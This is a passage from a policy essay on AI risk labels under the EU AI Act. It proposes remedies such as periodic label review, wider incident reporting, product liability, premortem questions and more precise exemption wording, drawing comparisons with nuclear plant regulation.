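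| | Matters a lot in the risk analysis | Matters little |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety-related" | Full requirements | Lighter requirements |
| Not "safety-related" | Extra attention | No special requirements |

Under this rule, a valve like the one that stuck open in 1979 could get extra attention even without the "safety-related" label.

The rule also requires a plant that uses it to review its categories at least once every two refuelling outages, or roughly every three to four years, taking account of changes to the plant and experience at other plants. "Safety-related" equipment with lighter requirements still has to work. The operator must inspect or test it, correct faults, and consider whether it is failing more often than the risk analysis assumed.

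An AI company could copy the feedback more easily than the analysis. Nuclear engineers have detailed models of their plants and decades of data on how often valves fail, while the CV company has nothing comparable for its converter. A risk analysis also covers only the failures the analysts thought of. But the company could write down an expected error rate, such as fewer than one misread diploma per 1,000 CVs, and reconsider the label if complaints suggest a higher one.

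Reviewing a risk label again does little good if the reviewers repeat the old reasoning, as Boeing's did after the 737 MAX redesign. A provider should therefore start each review with a blank form and the complaints it has received since the last review.

The strongest argument against change-based triggers is that they can discourage useful changes. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. EDRi warns that this encourages providers to launch early. The exemption also gives them a reason to delay a redesign, even one that would make the system safer. Reviewing a label after every update would also discourage changes, and would take a small company a lot of time. Lawmakers could limit this problem by excluding security patches and safety fixes, though companies would then have a reason to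 describe other changes as fixes.

### Incident reports from every tier

A system's risk label can be reconsidered after an incident only if someone reports the incident. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if a person has died. They must then investigate and take corrective action. Serious incidents include severe damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

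The reporting duty applies only to providers whose systems are already high-risk. This creates a circular problem, because the Commission must consider evidence of harm, including reports to national authorities, when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. Companies behind the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, so the Act partly covers products such as ChatGPT. But harms from a small companion app built on another company's model could still go unreported.

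Extending the duty would help counter complacency because the team would have to examine its own failures, and regulators could warn other companies with similar products. A shared record of the relief valves that had stuck open before the Three Mile Island accident might have prompted staff at one plant or more to consider what would happen if their own valve stuck.

Such a system could easily overwhelm regulators with reports. Limiting it to serious incidents would reduce the number, but the form should also have room for harms that fit no category, because the existing lists miss them.

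A reporting duty can also penalise the companies that search hardest for incidents. A team that investigates every complaint will find more of them than one that ignores complaints, and will look worse in the statistics. Levine gives an example from workplace safety. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled, though nothing suggests that the plants had become twice as dangerous.

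Regulators should therefore expect reports to rise when the duty begins, and should judge companies more by how quickly they respond than by how many incidents they report. Regulators could also protect those who report incidents. In American aviation, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

### Liability that no label removes

Lawsuits could make a company care about harms that no inspector is looking for. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive makes no exception for AI systems in low risk tiers.

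Product liability is also well suited to some unlisted harms. In general, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Whether officials had listed the harm makes no difference to this defence. A court may consider product-safety rules when deciding whether a product was defective, so a company might still mention its classification, but the classification alone does not protect it.

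In the effort model, liability gives developers more to lose if they miss a harm in the converter, as random inspections do. Liability works better against effort shifting than against complacency, because a complacent team does not expect harm and so does not expect to be sued.

The directive covers too few kinds of damage to replace other safeguards. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. A family whose child was harmed through a companion app might have a case. An applicant who missed an interview because the converter misread her diploma probably would not, since the directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. She might have a claim under another law, but she would first have to find out what had happened.

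Lawsuits are also slow, as the chatbot cases show, and the threat of being sued can make companies secretive. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, so a cautious lawyer may advise the team not to write down its doubts about a product.

### Asking how the label could be wrong

Before a provider signs an exemption, the law could require the provider to answer one more question, such as "If this exemption turns out to be a mistake a year from now, what will have happened?" The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a similar exercise, called a premortem, to project teams. Someone on the converter's team might answer that a customer had connected it to a script that rejects applicants with gaps between jobs. The team could then ask a few customers what they do with the output.

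The remedy targets complacency and has some experimental support. In Bowlin's experiment, auditors neglected seemingly safe accounts less after they were asked a similar question. But that question directed them to think about an opponent who was trying to exploit their blind spots. It is less clear that a general question would help a team foresee an accident. A general question also would not help if a company already knows about the problem and has assigned its testers elsewhere.

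The question should be separate from the ones that determine the legal class, because thinking about misuse led people to choose the wrong class in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues.

An extra question adds little work, but the answers could soon become standard phrases that a provider copies from one product to the next. An honest answer is also risky for the provider, because an authority can request the document and use it to argue that the exemption was wrong. Regulators could offer some protection to a provider that names a specific danger, tests for it and records the result, but they should not protect one that names a danger and then ignores it.

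### Saying what was checked

"Low-risk" describes an exemption poorly, because a system can meet one of the conditions and still be risky in other ways. An accurate label for the converter might read: "Exempt as a narrow procedural task, by the provider's own assessment. Nobody has checked its accuracy, security or accessibility for this purpose." For the residual class, "no specific duties" would be more accurate than "minimal risk".

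US medical device rules already restrict such language. A company that clears a device through the Food and Drug Administration's notification process may not suggest that the agency has officially approved it.

More precise wording should reduce complacency, since engineers could see from it which questions are still open. It should have little effect on effort shifting, because inspectors would visit the same products as before. It cannot influence people who never read the label, such as the IBM developer who considered regulatory issues not really his concern. If the warning appears on thousands of products, people may start to ignore it, as they do cookie notices.

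Unlike most of these remedies, new wording would be easy to test properly. The EU database could show a random half of the providers that register an exemption the words "not high-risk" and show the other half a list of what nobody has checked. Both groups would have the same legal duties. If the second group later tested its products more, or found more faults in them, the wording would be the likely cause.
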